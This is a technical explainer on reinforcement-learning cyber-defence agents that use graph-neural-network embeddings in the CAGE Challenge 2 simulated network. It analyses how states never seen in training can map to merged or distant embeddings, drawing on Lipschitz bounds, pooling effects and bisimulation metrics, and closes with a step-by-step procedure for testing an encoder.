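# Network defence policies built on learned embeddings, and what happens in states they were not trained on

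## What a network defence policy built on a learned embedding is

Autonomous cyber defence software monitors a computer network, detects attacks, and takes countermeasures without waiting for a human operator. Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulated network, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. In some of these systems, one neural network, the encoder, compresses the computer network's state into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A second neural network, the policy, uses the embedding rather than the full state to choose a defensive action.

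Training can only shape the policy's choices for embeddings that came up during training, and a live network can enter states that produce different ones. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, argue that nobody can then guarantee the defence of the network. Their one-paragraph argument relies on a lot of technical background, which is easiest to follow using the small simulated network that they and most others in the field use.

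### CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE Challenge 2 is a public competition from the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Its network belongs to an imaginary factory and has 13 hosts (computers) in three subnets, with firewalls in between. The first subnet holds five user machines. The second holds three enterprise servers and the machine from which the defender works. In the third are three operational hosts and the operational server, without which the factory stops. The topology, meaning which hosts and subnets exist and which of them can communicate, forces an attacker on a user machine to take over an enterprise server before the operational server comes within reach. (Host counts vary in the literature. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, list 11,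 because they leave out the attacker's starting machine and the defender's own.)

The network has a defender, an attacker and ordinary users, which the literature calls blue, red and green agents. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the attacker discovers the hosts on a subnet, finds out which services a host runs, exploits a weakness in one of those services, escalates its access to root (full control of the machine), and finally disrupts the operational server. The attacker starts every episode with root access on one user machine, User0, and the defender cannot remove it. The competition supplies two attack scripts. B-line has the network's layout built in and takes the shortest route to the operational server, while Meander explores, trying to take over every host on a subnet before moving to the next.

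The defender has 145 actions. Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, do not target a specific host. The other 143 come from 11 commands that can each target any of the 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely. Eight decoy commands each set up a different fake service that the attacker cannot exploit. Remove removes the attacker from a host if it has ordinary user access, but fails if it has root access. Restore works in both cases, but interrupts whatever the host was doing.

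Users matter here because their traffic can resemble an attack. The scenario description includes users who set off false alerts, but Nyberg and Johnson (2024) point out in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* that the competition's evaluation leaves them out. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) include them in the mathematical model of the challenge in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, where the activity observed at a host depends on both the attacker's last action and the number of clients requesting service.

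### States, rewards and what the defender cannot observe

Reinforcement learning usually casts such a problem as a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. On the factory network:

- $S$ is the set of states. In Le and Stadler's model a state records, for every host, how far the attacker has got, which services are running and which of them the attacker has scanned. They put the number of states in the order of $10^{39}$.
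- $A$ is the set of 145 actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the defender takes action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier than $s$ and $a$ affects this probability.
- $R$ is the reward, the score for one step.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

The attacker and the users have no symbol in this list. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, stress that everything except the defender belongs to the environment, so the behaviour of the attacker and the users is part of $P$. According to Le and Stadler, the defender moves first in each step of the challenge and the attacker second. The defender's next state therefore already reflects the attacker's move.

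Kiely and colleagues give the reward for one step as

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - v - r - 10\,d,$$

where $h$ is the number of user machines on which the attacker has root access, $v$ the number of such servers, $r$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. (The $-1$ in the bracket cancels the charge for User0.) Suppose the attacker has root on User0, on two more user machines and on one enterprise server. The step costs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points, or 2.2 if the defender restores a host in the same step. No defender can do better than zero. Le and Stadler's model already charges for hosts where the attacker has only user access, so anyone comparing scores across papers should check which version of the reward lies behind them.

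A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training aims to find a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$. Most defenders in this field learn their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far a single update can shift it. The learner has to make mistakes to improve, so it trains in a simulator. The simulator determines the training distribution, which is how often each state occurs while the encoder and the policy learn. A simulator with two scripted attackers and no users mostly produces states that those two attackers bring about.

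In practice, a defender receives an observation $o$ rather than the state $s$. This makes the process a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the tuple a set of possible observations and the probability of each given the state and the last action. In Le and Stadler's model, for example, when the attacker exploits a host and the intrusion detection system misses it, the defender's entry for that host reads "scanned", as it would after a harmless scan. The two cases need different responses, and only an Analyse action can distinguish them. Ramamurthy and Dhir's example state similarly lists User0 as not compromised, although by the rules of the challenge the attacker controls it from the first step.

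One observation may thus be too little to act on. Two common workarounds, described in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), are to feed the encoder several recent observations at once or to use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Neither can recover information that was missing from every observation.

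### From a list of hosts to a graph

The simulator's standard wrapper condenses each observation to four bits per host, two for the kind of activity and two for the level of the attacker's access. Thirteen hosts make a vector of 52 bits. A policy can take this vector as input without an encoder, and many competition entries did roughly that.

The drawback is that bits 1 to 4 always stand for the same machine. Dudman and Bull (2025) explain in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that the neural network's input and output layers have to match the lists of observations and actions, so the defender fits only networks of one size and layout. Adding a fourteenth host increases the vector to 56 bits and the action list to 156, and somebody then has to build and train a larger neural network. Ramamurthy and Dhir report that shuffling the hosts in the list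 makes such a policy underperform even on the network it was trained on. Designers use an encoder because real networks gain and lose machines all the time.

Ramamurthy and Dhir's encoder takes a graph in which every host and every subnet is a node. The edges follow the network's access rules and are undirected where traffic can flow both ways and directed where it can flow only one way. A decoy adds another node, with one directed edge connecting it to the source host and another connecting it to the host where the defender deployed it.

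Each node has seven features. Three mark its type (subnet, host or decoy), with a 1 for the type that applies and 0 for the other two. Two bits encode its activity and two its compromise status, since each of these can take four values. In the printed example, Enterprise2 has the activity "Exploit" and the status "User", Enterprise0 and User4 have the status "User" with no current activity, and the other ten hosts are idle and uncompromised. The features don't include names or addresses, so two idle, uncompromised hosts start with identical vectors, and only their connections can make them differ.

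Connections enter by message passing, the operation at the heart of most graph neural networks. In each round every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them, and updates its own:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \text{ a neighbour of } v\big\}\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $l$. Training determines the weights in these functions, and every node uses the same weights, so adding nodes does not add weights. AGGREGATE must be a function such as a sum, mean or maximum, whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs, so the order of the list does not affect the defender.

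A toy version with one number per node shows how the mechanism works. Three nodes form a chain: User4, the user subnet and the enterprise subnet. Each node's number starts at 1 if the node is compromised and 0 otherwise. Each node then adds the largest of its neighbours' numbers to its own. Nyberg and Johnson's encoder has the same structure, with learned functions around the maximum.

| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
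|---|---|---|---|
| User4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| User subnet | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Enterprise subnet | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After two rounds, the enterprise subnet's number reflects a compromise two edges away. Ramamurthy and Dhir's encoder also uses information from up to two hops away. Nyberg and Johnson explain that the right number of rounds depends on the graph and the task, because too few leave the node vectors with too little information to distinguish one node from another, and too many make all the vectors drift towards the same values.

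### From the graph to one vector, and to an action

Pooling then combines the node vectors into a single embedding. Ramamurthy and Dhir take the mean, which in the toy example is (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. A real embedding has more coordinates. Dudman and Bull's has 70, and they sum over hosts instead of taking the mean. The embedding has the same length for any number of hosts, so the policy that takes it as input can keep its shape when the network grows.

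For the action, Ramamurthy and Dhir use two small networks in sequence. The first assigns each node a number $e_i$, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)},$$

after a mask has ruled out certain nodes. The defender draws a host from these probabilities, and the second network then gives a distribution over the actions available on that host. Anyone who wants to rebuild this should notice a loose end. The first network turns one vector into one number, so scoring every host takes one vector per host, and the paper does not explain how these vectors relate to the pooled one. Nyberg and Johnson avoid the question by scoring the node vectors directly. Dudman and Bull really do work from the pooled vector alone. Their policy picks one of five generic actions, such as re-imaging the most compromised host, and a separate rule works out which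 host that is.

Designs also differ in when the encoder learns. In two of Ramamurthy and Dhir's three variants, the encoder and the policy learn together from the reward. In the third, the encoder first learns to reconstruct sample graphs, and its weights are then frozen while the policy trains. All three variants also have a stage between encoder and policy that reshapes the embedding by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. In every case the embedding serves as the state in the decision process, so the policy cannot use any distinction that the encoder has dropped.

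### The manifold hypothesis

Thirteen hosts can be connected in $2^{78}$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, different undirected wiring patterns, without counting which hosts are compromised. Working networks use hardly any of these patterns, because administrators group machines into subnets and restrict the traffic between them. The manifold hypothesis generalises this observation. It holds that natural data concentrate near a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold, even when each item takes many numbers to describe. Ramamurthy and Dhir assume that this is also true of network topologies and their states, which they compare with photographs of faces, which fall into groups by age, lighting or expression. Their encoder is meant to put all states of one topology into one cluster, with similar topologies close by, in the latent space, which is the space of all embeddings.

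They treat this as an assumption and say that their training objectives rely on it. For networks it is at best an idealisation. The features are bits, and a host is either there or not, so the training states are a finite set of separate points, and the method adds any smooth surface through them.

The hope behind it is reasonable all the same. Echchahed and Castro list continuity among the marks of a good representation: states with neighbouring embeddings should have similar values, so that what the policy learned for one carries over to the next. Without some such carrying-over no defender could work at all. Ramamurthy and Dhir train for two million steps. Even if every step had produced a new state of the one factory network, that would cover two million out of some $10^{39}$. (Many of those combinations can never arise in play, so the comparison exaggerates, but not by enough to change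 the conclusion.)

An out-of-distribution state is a state of the network that training never or almost never produced. An off-manifold embedding is a vector that lies far from the embeddings of all training states. With a fixed encoder, a state that occurred in training cannot have an off-manifold embedding, because its own vector is among those from which the distance is measured. But a state that never occurred in training often has an embedding close to those of training states. For example, if training only ever used 13 hosts, connecting an idle fourteenth to the factory's user subnet produces a new state. The graph grows from 16 nodes (13 hosts and 3 subnets) to 17, so the new node moves the mean of the node vectors by one seventeenth of the difference between its vector and the old mean, plus the effect of its messages on nearby nodes. The embedding may hardly move. Cutting off an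 entire subnet alters the messages at many nodes at once and could move the embedding a long way.

The term "off-manifold" is also slightly misleading, because an embedding may lie far from all the training embeddings and still represent an ordinary network that training happened not to include.

### Ramamurthy and Dhir's argument

The argument stands in a passage on discontinuities in the latent space. It runs as follows.

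1. From some initial state, the defender takes an action, and the network's embedding moves to a new position.
2. In the next round the attacker or a user acts, and the embedding moves again.
3. The new state lies outside the network data on which the encoder and the policy trained.
4. The defender "cannot provide guarantees for the defense of a network" there, because the embedding lies in a region that its training did not cover.
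5. Any further action by the defender can carry the state still further from the familiar regions.

This can happen even when the defender makes no mistake. Its action may be sensible and lead to a familiar state, but the next move, which it does not control, can then lead to an unfamiliar one. The paper lists host activity, attacks and defensive measures as triggers, and gives the isolation of a subnet as an example of a large shift. CAGE Challenge 2 allows few changes of that kind, since its hosts and links stay fixed and only decoys add nodes in Ramamurthy and Dhir's graph. In the later CAGE Challenge 4, which Dudman and Bull use, the number of active hosts can vary between episodes and the defender can block traffic to a whole zone.

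The paper illustrates the argument with two diagrams but does not support it with measurements. The first shows the known regions as coloured patches on a plane, with arrows leaving them. The second shows the favourable case, in which each party's action lands in a known region. Neither diagram plots the output of a trained encoder. The paper does not report distances between new embeddings and training embeddings, or how often an episode leaves the known regions.

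Step 4 is also weaker than it may sound. The policy has no guarantee in a region it has never been in, but it may well choose a good action there. The paper also doesn't prove a bound on performance inside the known regions, where the policy has trained. The caption for its companion diagram includes the phrase "guaranteeing a valid defensive action", but no theorem supports it.

The link between steps 3 and 4 is more doubtful. Step 3 concerns the state of the network and step 4 its embedding, and the idle fourteenth machine shows that a new state can have a familiar embedding. The encoder determines whether an unfamiliar state maps to an empty region of the latent space or to the same place as a familiar state that calls for a different response. In the second case, the policy would act as if nothing had changed, and no measure of distance in the latent space would reveal the problem.

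In step 5, further actions can take the defender further from the states it was trained on, but they can also bring it back. Restore, for example, is meant to return a host to a known condition. Experiments would have to measure how often a defender chooses such an action in states it never encountered in training.

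## Checking the embedding for merged states and jumps

In their paper, Ramamurthy and Dhir use the word "discontinuity" for four different things, and each needs its own test.

- Gaps between clusters of embeddings. The paper wants a latent space without discontinuities between topologies, yet its design deliberately places dissimilar topologies far apart. Some empty space between clusters is therefore normal, and it can do harm only when the network enters a state whose embedding falls there.
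- A jump in a map, where two inputs lie close together and their outputs lie far apart. The paper discusses jumps mainly in the decoder, which turns latent vectors back into graphs, and in the maps of its transport stage.
- A mismatch between the distribution of encoded states and the distribution of observed data. The passage with the argument uses the word in this sense. It concerns which states occur and how often, so an encoder without any jumps can still suffer from it.
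- An abrupt change of the computer network itself. In one experiment the topology changes halfway through an episode, and the paper calls this a discontinuous environment. The defender had also trained on the new topology, so the change was abrupt without leading anywhere unfamiliar.

A builder can check the encoder alone for jumps, before knowing which states the live network will enter. The builder can use the same measurements to find merged states, the opposite fault, in which different network states receive the same or nearly the same embedding.

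### Continuity is the wrong test

Any encoder would pass a continuity test, because network states form a finite set of separate points, and every function on such a set is continuous, even one that gives each state a random vector. The usual encoder is also continuous when its inputs can vary smoothly, because it combines matrix multiplications, additions and activation functions such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), all of which are continuous. A small enough change in a host's features therefore causes only a small change in the embedding.

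It is more useful to ask how steep the encoder is, and that requires a distance between networks as well as one between embeddings. Write $\rho(G,G')$ for the distance between two network states and $E(G)$ for the embedding of $G$. Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues (2024), in *FSW-GNN*, call an encoder bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0 < c \le C$ such that, for every pair of states,

$$c\,\rho(G,G') \;\le\; \lVert E(G)-E(G')\rVert \;\le\; C\,\rho(G,G').$$

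The right-hand inequality is the upper Lipschitz bound. If no finite $C$ satisfies it, the encoder jumps. The left-hand inequality is the lower Lipschitz bound, and if no positive $c$ satisfies it, the encoder merges states that differ under $\rho$.

For a finite collection of states, the largest ratio of embedding distance to network distance can always serve as $C$. A positive $c$ also exists unless two different states have the same embedding. In practice, therefore, a very large $C$ indicates a jump, and a very small $c$ indicates merging. Multiplying all embeddings by ten makes both constants ten times larger but leaves the relative distances between embeddings unchanged, so the ratio $C/c$, which Sverdlov and colleagues use as a bound on the distortion, is more informative than either constant alone. With $C = 2$ and $c = 0.001$, one change to the network could move the embedding 2,000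 times as far as another change of the same size.

### A distance between networks

The simplest $\rho$ counts edits, one for every host, link or feature that differs. It takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for where in the network the edits are. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) defines a distance that follows how message passing works.

They give each node a computation tree. The node is the root, its neighbours form the second level, the neighbours' neighbours form the third (the root turns up again here, because messages travel back), and so on. The distance between two trees $T_a$ and $T_b$ with root vectors $x_a$ and $x_b$ is

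$$\mathrm{TD}(T_a,T_b) = \lVert x_a - x_b\rVert + w\cdot \mathrm{OT}(\text{subtrees of } T_a,\ \text{subtrees of } T_b).$$

Here OT is the smallest total tree distance over all ways of pairing one tree's subtrees with the other's, and $w$ is a weight that depends on the level. If one tree has fewer subtrees, blank trees with a zero vector make the numbers equal. Pairing the trees of one network with those of another in the same way gives the tree mover's distance between the networks.

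One example is the chain of User4, the user subnet and the enterprise subnet. In the clean chain every number is 0, and in the compromised chain User4's number is 1. For an encoder with two rounds of message passing, the trees have three levels, and their matching weights are 1, 2 and 1, a row of Pascal's triangle. User4's number appears once as a root, once on a second level (in the user subnet's tree) and twice on a third level (in the enterprise subnet's tree and again in its own). The distance between the two chains is therefore 1×1 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 5. An encoder that adds each node's number to its neighbours' numbers gives the three nodes 2, 2 and 1 after two rounds, so with sum pooling the embedding also moves by 5.

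### Upper bounds: graph encoders can be steep

That agreement is a special case of a theorem. Chuang and Jegelka prove that the output of a common sum-based graph network changes by at most the tree mover's distance times the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Every layer in the chain has constant 1, and the bound holds with equality. For three learned layers with constant 10 each, the bound would be 1,000 times the distance. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) proves upper bounds for several other message-passing designs. An ordinary graph encoder therefore cannot jump in the strict sense, but its output can change steeply enough to look like a jump.

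Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) show in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* that some attention-based pooling functions have no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three distances they consider, and they cite an earlier proof that standard self-attention has none either. Two of Ramamurthy and Dhir's three variants contain attention layers, as does Dudman and Bull's defender. Their input features are bits, so the inputs are bounded. For a fixed number of hosts, their Lipschitz constant is therefore finite if the distance pairs hosts one to one, though it may still be large.

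Chuang and Jegelka also bound the effect of single changes. Removing a node or link, or altering a node's features, can change the embedding more if the node has a large computation tree, because the change then affects the trees of many other nodes. Ignoring decoys, a user machine in Ramamurthy and Dhir's graph is linked only to its subnet, while the subnet node is linked to all its hosts. Losing the subnet node can therefore have a far larger effect than losing the machine. These are upper bounds, so the actual change may be much smaller.

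The exact Lipschitz constant of a trained encoder is generally infeasible to compute. Nikolentzos and Skianis note that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Multiplying the constants of the layers usually overestimates the true constant. Chuang and Jegelka instead take the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over a sample of graph pairs. This cannot overestimate the constant, but it can underestimate it because the sample may miss the worst pair. On a set of molecules, the resulting bound was reasonably tight for random changes to the graph.

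They also tested whether the distance predicts failure. They sorted a set of protein graphs by size into eight groups of 125 and trained on the group with either the smallest or the largest graphs. The distance from the training group to each of the other groups correlated with the drop in accuracy at 0.97 after training on the largest graphs and at 0.83 after training on the smallest, which is the case closer to a defender whose network grows. The tasks were classification rather than control, so these figures suggest that the distance is worth recording but don't establish a safe limit for a defender.

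The distance is also slow to compute for large graphs. A pair of graphs with about 30 nodes took 0.34 seconds, and a pair with about 284 nodes took 32 seconds. In the worst case, the time grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of nodes, so a pair of 1,000-host networks would take more than 20 minutes. Counting edits is more practical for single edits in a large network.

### Lower bounds: how graph encoders merge states

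The lower bound is harder to satisfy. Some merging is unavoidable because message passing can separate two graphs only if the Weisfeiler-Leman test can. This test labels every node with its features, repeatedly replaces each label with a combination of that label and the neighbours' labels, and then compares the two graphs' collections of labels.

Take six subnets, each with the same number of idle hosts, and connect them either in one ring of six or in two separate rings of three. Every subnet has two neighbouring subnets in both cases, so every round gives all six subnets the same vector, and no pooling function can tell the two networks apart. The attacker can reach all six subnets in one of them and only three in the other. (The graph transformer in two of Ramamurthy and Dhir's variants also receives the distances between nodes, which differ here, so it can separate the two.)

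Even when separation is possible in theory, it can be too weak to use. Davidson and Dym give the example of two networks with two nodes each, one with the values $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and the other with $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Both pairs sum to zero. Passing each value through ReLU with a threshold $b$ before summing separates the pairs only if $b$ lies between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the threshold is drawn at random between $-1$ and 1, this has a 2% chance of happening. A wide encoder has many thresholds, so a few will probably fall in that range, but a narrow encoder may have none there.

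To measure how weak the separation gets, they replace the lower bound with $c\,\rho^{\alpha}$ and average over randomly drawn weights. An exponent $\alpha$ of 1 gives the lower Lipschitz bound, and a larger exponent means that small differences shrink further. For sum-based networks with $K$ rounds, $\alpha$ is at least $1 + (K+1)/2$ with ReLU and at least $2^{K+1}$ with smooth activation functions. For two rounds, these minimums are 2.5 and 8. In the worst case, a network distance of 0.1 shrinks to the order of 0.003 with ReLU and 0.00000001 with smooth activation functions. The second difference is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent between values around 1.

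Davidson and Dym then trained classifiers on pairs of graphs built to exploit this weakness. Three standard graph networks and two sum-based networks of their own scored 0.5, no better than guessing. Their SortMPNN, which sorts the neighbours' values instead of summing them, scored 1.0, as did a variant whose thresholds adapt to the data. The differences were small on ordinary molecule and protein datasets. On one, SortMPNN reached 91.0% and a standard network reached 89.4%, each with a spread of about six points.

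The exponents describe what happens as the distance between two inputs shrinks towards zero, but different observed network states cannot get arbitrarily close, because they always differ by at least one bit or link. Equal sums can still occur with bits, for example in the two bits for a host's compromise status. Two hosts with codes 01 and 10 have the sum 11, and so do two hosts with codes 00 and 11. An encoder that only added up raw features would merge these two situations, although one of them might include an untouched machine and a fully compromised one. Learned layers before the sum can distinguish them, but a builder should check that they do.

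Some encoders have been proven to preserve distances. SortMPNN satisfies the lower bound, but it pads each neighbourhood to a maximum size fixed in advance, which is awkward for a subnet that may grow. Sverdlov and colleagues avoid the padding with an encoder that projects the neighbours' vectors onto a line, sorts the results, treats them as a distribution, and records some of its frequencies and the number of neighbours. They prove both bounds for graphs up to a given size with bounded features, and present their design as the first message-passing network for which both hold in full. The proof doesn't extend to pairs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot separate, so the two ring networks would still merge.

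### What pooling does to one compromise

Pooling is worth checking separately because its effect is easy to calculate. If a compromise moves one host's vector by a distance of 1, and we ignore messages between neighbours, the pooled vector moves by 1/n under mean pooling over n hosts and by 1 under sum pooling.

| Hosts | Move with mean pooling | Move with sum pooling | Length of the summed embedding, relative to 13 hosts |
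|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.077 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 77 |

The last column assumes that all the hosts have similar vectors. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove the general version. For networks with a fixed number $M$ of hosts, mean pooling has Lipschitz constant $1/M$ and sum pooling has constant 1. These constants are for the matching distance, which is the smallest total distance between host vectors when each host in one network is paired with a different host in the other.

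Ramamurthy and Dhir evaluate one of their defenders, which uses mean pooling, on a network with 1,000 hosts. Message passing may reduce the effect there, since after two rounds a compromise can influence every host in the same subnet.

If a policy trained on 13 hosts used sum pooling on a network of 1,000, it would receive vectors about 77 times longer than any it had in training, so the embedding would be off-manifold even if every host were idle. Dudman and Bull sum and then normalise. If normalising means dividing the vector by its own length, it removes the excess length but shrinks the effect of one compromise back to about 0.001.

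Neither kind of pooling makes a compromise easier to distinguish from other activity. If false alerts triggered by ordinary users' activity change ten other hosts' vectors in the same step, those changes also move the embedding, and dividing by 1,000 shrinks every change by the same factor.

Nikolentzos and Skianis compare three distances. When the number of hosts can vary, each pooling function is Lipschitz under only one of them, and that distance shows which differences between states the function can lose.

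- Mean pooling goes with the earth mover's distance, which compares proportions. Ten hosts with one compromised have the same mean as 100 hosts with ten compromised.
- Maximum pooling goes with the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far any host in one network is from the most similar host in the other. One compromised host and nine identical compromised hosts have the same maximum.
- Sum pooling goes with the matching distance, which charges the full length of a host's vector for each unpaired host. It can register both of these differences.

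The bound for sums can fail again when a learned layer comes before the pooling. Adding a host with a nearly zero vector adds almost nothing to the matching distance, but the layer may turn that vector into a large one. Ramamurthy and Dhir's features prevent this at the input, because every node's vector has a 1 for its type.

### When a small distance changes a decision

A small move in the embedding does not in itself lose information, because a computer can easily store a difference of 0.001 and the networks after the encoder can respond strongly to it. The size of the move matters because it affects how strongly those networks have to respond.

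Consider the value function, which gives the expected sum of discounted rewards from a state onwards. Suppose that two states have embeddings 0.01 apart and that their true values differ by 10 points, the charge for one step with a disrupted operational server. A value function with Lipschitz constant 100 can assign them values at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 point apart. The remaining 9 points are error, and even if the two states share it equally, the estimate is wrong by 4.5 on each. In general, for embeddings a distance $\delta$ apart and a value function with Lipschitz constant $K$, at least one of the two errors is no smaller than

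$$\frac{|V(s)-V(t)| - K\delta}{2}.$$

To fit both values, the function would need a constant of at least 1,000. But a function that steep may also change its estimate by 10 points when a harmless event, such as an idle machine joining the network, moves the embedding by 0.01. Echchahed and Castro ask for continuity in both the function and the policy, which would avoid such steepness.

A similar calculation applies to the policy. Suppose it scores two actions, Sleep and Restore, and the difference between the scores has Lipschitz constant 100. Sleep currently leads by 0.4. A change that moves the embedding by 0.01 can shift the difference by up to 1, so Restore could then lead by 0.6. If it does, a defender that always takes the higher-scoring action switches from Sleep to Restore, and one that samples its action from a softmax over the two scores reduces the probability of Sleep from 60%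 to 35%.

The same numbers also give a distance within which the action can't change. If Sleep leads by 0.4 and the constant is 100, Sleep stays ahead after any move in the embedding shorter than 0.004. In the mean pooling example, one compromise on a network of 13 hosts moves the embedding by 0.077, which could make the defender switch to Restore. On a network of 1,000 hosts, it moves the embedding by 0.001, so the defender keeps choosing Sleep even if the host needs restoring.

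A change of action between two states may be correct, or harmless if both actions are about equally good. Judging whether it is a mistake requires some measure of what the two states lead to, as well as the embedding distance and the change itself.

### Bisimulation: which states may share an embedding

Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup proposed such a measure in 2004, the bisimulation metric. Two states are close under it if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states. In the form that Echchahed and Castro describe as common in practice, it is

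$$d(s,t) = \max_{a}\Big[\,|R(s,a)-R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big].$$

$W_d$ is the optimal transport distance between the two distributions of next states, with $d$ as the distance between individual states. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts from a provisional $d$ and applies it repeatedly until the result stops changing.

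Two states might differ only in whether the attacker already has access to an enterprise server that can reach the operational server. If the defender chooses Sleep, the attacker disrupts the operational server on the next step in one state but not in the other, and afterwards both networks continue identically. If we ignore the small penalties for compromised hosts, the next states are 10 points apart. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and no other action that separates the two more, the present states are 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 apart, although a list of hosts would show only one difference. Two states that differ only in a detail with no effect on rewards or later events are at distance 0.

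This distance has a guarantee attached. If $V^*$ is the value under the best possible policy, then $|V^*(s)-V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$. It also follows from the formula that taking the best action for $s$ in state $t$, and acting optimally afterwards, loses at most $2d(s,t)$. An encoder may therefore merge states at distance 0 without any loss. (Some versions define the metric on a different scale. In *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) the value difference can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, which is a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a threshold from one paper may not suit another.)

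Two states should not be merged just because they have equal values. If User1 and User2 play the same role in the network, a compromise of either has the same value, but restoring User1 helps only if User1 is the compromised host. Bisimulation assigns a nonzero distance to these two states, whereas an encoder with symmetric pooling gives them the same embedding. The merge is harmless if another part of the defender selects the host, as Dudman and Bull's targeting rule does. Echchahed and Castro describe a looser variant, lax bisimulation, that can match "restore User1" in one state with "restore User2" in the other. It also allows the states to have different sets of actions, so it is better suited to networks of different sizes. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also extends the metric to states from different decision processes.

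Bisimulation can also guide the training of an encoder, as in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang et al., 2021). Its method, DBC, penalises the squared difference between the distance of two embeddings and the bisimulation distance of the two states. According to Echchahed and Castro, DBC made policies more robust to irrelevant visual distractions, but its embeddings can collapse to nearly a single point or grow without limit. Collapse is a risk when rewards are rare or almost constant, because all states then look equivalent early in training. A defended network produces such rewards when the attacker has made little progress. DBC also assumes that next states follow a bell curve, which poorly describes an exploit that either succeeds or fails.

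Calculating the maximum over 145 actions for every pair of states is not feasible, so many methods compare only what happens under the current policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) describes this version as scalable for that reason. The risk for a defender is that it can merge states that call for different actions. If the current policy always restores a suspicious host, user access and root access both end in the same clean host, so the metric allows the encoder to merge them. The policy then cannot learn that the less disruptive Remove action would have been enough for user access.

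The full metric errs in the other direction. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) calls it conservative because it separates two states whenever some sequence of actions distinguishes them, even if no sensible policy would use that sequence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the usual definition measures differences in rewards imprecisely and fixes in advance their weight relative to differences in next states. They report good results with a revised version on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

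None of Ramamurthy and Dhir's three loss functions includes a bisimulation term. In their third variant, the encoder gets no signal from the reward, so nothing ties the distance between two embeddings to a difference in value. That variant still did best in most of their comparisons, so the omission evidently did not make it fail on their networks. A builder can measure whether the variant's encoder merges states that need different actions.

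### A procedure for measuring

The method is to change one thing about a network state and record what happens to the embedding, the action and the value.

1. Save complete simulator states from many points in many episodes, with every available attacker. Observations alone are not enough, because step 5 has to restart the simulator from each state.

2. Make one change at a time. In CAGE Challenge 2 each host has four possible activities and four possible compromise statuses, which gives 15 alternatives per host and 195 for the whole network. Then add or remove one idle host, one link and one decoy. Leave out combinations that the rules of the simulator exclude.

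3. Measure how far the embedding moves, at the point where the policy takes its input. In Ramamurthy and Dhir's design this is after the transport stage. Divide by the typical distance between consecutive states in an episode, since the raw units are arbitrary. Also record the observation and the node vectors before pooling. If a difference disappears, these records show where.

4. Compare the action probabilities. Half the sum of their absolute differences gives a number between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). Note separately whether the most probable action changes.

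5. Estimate the change in value by running episodes from both states. The defender's own value network can't replace this step, because it gives merged states the same estimate. Run each plausible first action in both states and let the policy continue from there, which shows whether the states need different actions.

Step 5 requires many episodes. If the total reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes 800 episodes from each state. It therefore makes sense to run this step only on the pairs with the smallest and the largest moves in step 3. The results fall into four groups.

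| Embedding moves | Value or best action changes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Little | No | Harmless merging, which is the purpose of an encoder |
| Little | Yes | Merged states; the policy must be very steep or it will make mistakes |
| Far | No | A jump; a harmless event may carry the embedding into an empty region |
| Far | Yes | The encoder separates states that need separating |

Reordering the host list is a good control. It should not change the embedding from a graph encoder, and if it does, the code has a bug.

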